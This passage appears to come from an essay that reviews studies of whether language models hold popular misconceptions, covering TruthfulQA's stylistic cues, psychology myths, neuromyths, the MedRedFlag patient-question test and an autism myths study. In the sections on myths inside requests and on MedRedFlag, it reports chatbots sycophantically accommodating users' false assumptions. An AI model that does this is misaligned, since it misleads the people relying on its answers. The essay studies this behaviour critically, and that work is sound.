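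Negative words were the biggest clue to which answers were true. The word "no" appears in 195 of the true answers and 49 of the false ones, while "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a team that trained a small Qwen model on the answers alone and scored 83 percent. That model processed the words themselves, so some of its success may have come from knowledge of the world.

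For comparison, the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, by the eight-billion-parameter Granite 3.3, though the two figures measure different things. A model that small is unlikely to be the best available, so the leaderboard is probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

The stylistic clue is hard to remove because correcting a popular error usually means denying it. Namjoo and colleagues deleted the pairs in which style was the most useful clue until the classifier was right only 52.2 percent of the time. This left 476 pairs, and some categories lost far more pairs than others.

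| Category | Pairs before | Pairs after |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitions | 22 | 6 |
| Myths and fairytales | 21 | 6 |
| Nutrition | 16 | 3 |
| Psychology | 19 | 6 |
| Paranormal | 26 | 10 |
| Health | 55 | 31 |
| History | 24 | 19 |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 78 |

Superstitions fit the skeptic's first premise best, but the cleaned test has only six questions about them. A model that had merely learned to deny remarkable claims would do well on the other sixteen, because the correct answer to most of them is that nothing happens.

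Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned test as on the full one, with a correlation of 0.915. The clues therefore don't seem to explain most of the differences between models, though they could still have raised every model's score without much changing the ranking.

The clues can also mislead researchers who train classifiers to detect truth from a model's internal states, because the classifiers may partly detect denial instead. Namjoo and colleagues trained such classifiers on nine models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the cleaned version. They tested them on 131 new pairs, written by a language model, in which the false answer was long, hedged and full of negatives, while the true one was short and positive. For Llama 3.2, the classifier trained on the full version chose the true answer in only 26.7 percent of the pairs. Training on the cleaned version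 raised this to 45 percent, still below chance. The cleaned version helped significantly for five of the nine models.

### Myths about psychology and the brain

On other collections of myths, models have often done better than people. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four chatbots 50 statements from a book on popular psychology, including the claims that we use only ten percent of our brains and that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent and GPT-4o 24 percent. The two groups of people in the study used for comparison accepted 51 and 63 percent.

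The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. The researchers counted "false" as the correct response to every statement, so a model that called everything false would have had a perfect score. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by including surprising but true statements. Some of the 50 supposed myths are also debatable. For example, a model that agrees that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm has not clearly made a mistake.

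Three of the four chatbots were easy to sway. Koopman and Zuccon asked each one to write a passage supporting a myth, then gave it the passage as information and asked whether the myth was true. Llama 3.3 now accepted 65 percent of the myths, Gemini 51 percent, GPT-4o 41 percent and Llama 4 only 4 percent. When the passage instead explained why the statement was a myth, GPT-4o accepted 8 percent and the others accepted none.

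The researchers conclude that the models contain both points of view, which fits the idea that a network can store the popular belief alongside the correction. But the second request described the statement as a myth, so the models could have generated a plausible refutation even if nothing they had learned counted against the statement.

Koopman and Zuccon don't know why the models did better than people. The training text may contain more pages that refute these myths than support them. They suggest training an open model on text chosen to support or refute particular myths. Such an experiment could test the skeptic's argument directly. Researchers could remove every article that debunks a myth, keep the measurements that bear on it, and see whether a base model still learns the truth.

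Models seem to make fewer errors about the brain than teachers do. In one study, teachers in Britain and the Netherlands accepted an average of 49 percent of the false statements about the brain, or "neuromyths". Over 90 percent in each country believed that students learn better when lessons match their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. Teachers who knew more about the brain tended to believe more of the myths, so a well-informed writer isn't always a reliable source. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of statements to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which identified the myths more accurately than people had.

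### Myths inside a request

A teacher who believes in learning styles is more likely to ask a chatbot for materials for her visual learners than to ask whether learning styles exist. Richter and colleagues rewrote the myths as such requests, and the chatbots often failed to point out the false assumption. They pointed it out much more often when the request told them to correct unsupported assumptions. Asking them to base the answer on scientific evidence had little effect.

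The researchers think the likely cause is sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user believes. The chatbots could reject the same myths when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the failures. The skeptic's conclusion is about what a model represents, not what it states in failures like these.

*MedRedFlag* (2026) describes a similar test with 100 real questions from patients, each containing at least one false assumption. The researchers recorded how often a model addressed at least one of the false assumptions and how often it accommodated them by providing the information the patient asked for, and a single answer could do both.

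| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated false assumptions | Did both, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 80% | 52% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 24% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5's percentages add up to 161, so at least 61 of its 100 answers did both. Shi's fine-tuned models behaved somewhat similarly when they stated a correction but still reasoned from the old fact. The chatbots may have answered the patients' questions as they did simply because developers train them to provide what people ask for.

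A parent could therefore read that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive and, in the same answer, get advice on calming a child after a sugar high. If a test only had questions about whether myths are true, the model that gave this answer would be marked correct.

### The autism study

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) found that people made fewer errors about autism than models did. In the study, 178 people in Spain and three models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) responded to 28 statements about autism, 18 of them myths and 10 facts. The reported error rate was 36.2 percent for people and 44.8 percent for the models, which ranged from 41.6 percent for GPT-4 to 48.7 percent for Gemini.

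According to the researchers, the models did better than people on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism or that autism is a mental illness. They did worse than people on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives and their schooling, such as that autistic people have no empathy or can't keep up with school. The researchers suggest that someone who knows an autistic person has seen evidence against these myths, whereas a model has learned about autism only from text, which often describes it as a set of deficits.

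If this were right, it would support the skeptic's view. Daily life with an autistic friend produces a lot of evidence that nobody writes down, so a model trained on text would miss it. The model would then do well on myths that scientists have publicly refuted and badly on those that people mostly correct through experience.

But the reported scores don't fit the paper's own figures. On average, 22 percent of participants agreed with each myth, and 28 percent failed to agree with each fact. Together these give an error rate of about 24 percent, not the reported 36.2 percent.

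One possible explanation is that the researchers averaged agreement with all the statements, whether true or false. For the participants, that average is about 37 percent, close to the reported figure. In that case, agreeing with a true statement would have raised the "error rate". A model that agreed with all ten facts and 14 percent of the myths would have scored 44.8 percent, despite accepting fewer myths than the participants. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't report the models' responses to individual statements.

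The scoring also treated people and models differently. The researchers counted a person who chose the neutral middle of the five-point scale as not believing a myth, but recorded each model's response as a percentage of agreement. They tested the models in May 2025 but don't give the exact versions or the wording of the prompts, so others can't easily repeat the test.

The explanation about personal contact is untested too. About 20 percent of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, but the researchers don't compare their answers with everyone else's. Only 15.2 percent of all participants agreed that autistic people have no empathy. Even if nobody with a close relationship agreed, only about 19 percent of the others did. So most people without such a relationship didn't agree with the myth, and they may have learned it was false from casual acquaintances, awareness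 campaigns or reading.

The study is therefore weak evidence that models' answers contain more myths about autism than people's do. The idea behind it is still worth testing. A better study would compare the answers of people who have personal contact with autistic people and people who don't, then check which group's answers the models match.

### Results that nobody knows yet

Like lists of famous errors, all these tests include only errors that someone has already corrected, and a model may have read the same corrections that researchers use to mark its answers. High scores on these tests show that models can learn from published corrections, but they can't show how well models do on errors that nobody has corrected.

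Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking models to predict the results of experiments. *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on one such study. According to Richter and colleagues, Xiaoliang Luo's team took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the findings, for instance by replacing "increase" with "decrease", but kept the background and methods the same. Language models picked the real version 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for neuroscientists.

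The test is close to Yudkowsky's example of predicting a paper's results section. Luo and his colleagues counted the version a model gave the higher probability as its choice, so they used the same predictions that pretraining rewards. They found that base models did better than versions post-trained for chat. The result is good evidence for the optimist's view in a field where the training text contains thousands of reports of experiments, but much weaker evidence for it in subjects where most of the text repeats a belief.

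In 2024, Luke Hewitt and his colleagues asked GPT-4, a post-trained model, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, whose results the model could not simply have remembered.

A model can predict experimental results accurately on average and still share popular errors, because many experiments turn out roughly as people expect. Suppose 85 of 100 experiments do so and the other 15 go the opposite way. A model that always predicts what most people expect will be right 85 percent of the time. Another model could get the same score by correctly predicting 73 of the expected results and 12 of the surprising ones. Only the second model has learned something that would help it correct popular errors.

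To distinguish them, researchers could ask the public to predict each result before the experiment, then score the models only on the results that most people got wrong. The experiments would need to be large or repeated several times, because surprising findings are more likely to be flukes. In a project that reported in 2015, psychologists repeated 100 published studies, and the more surprising findings held up less often. When a finding doesn't hold up, a model that predicted the ordinary result might have been right, even though the original experiment seemed to prove it wrong.
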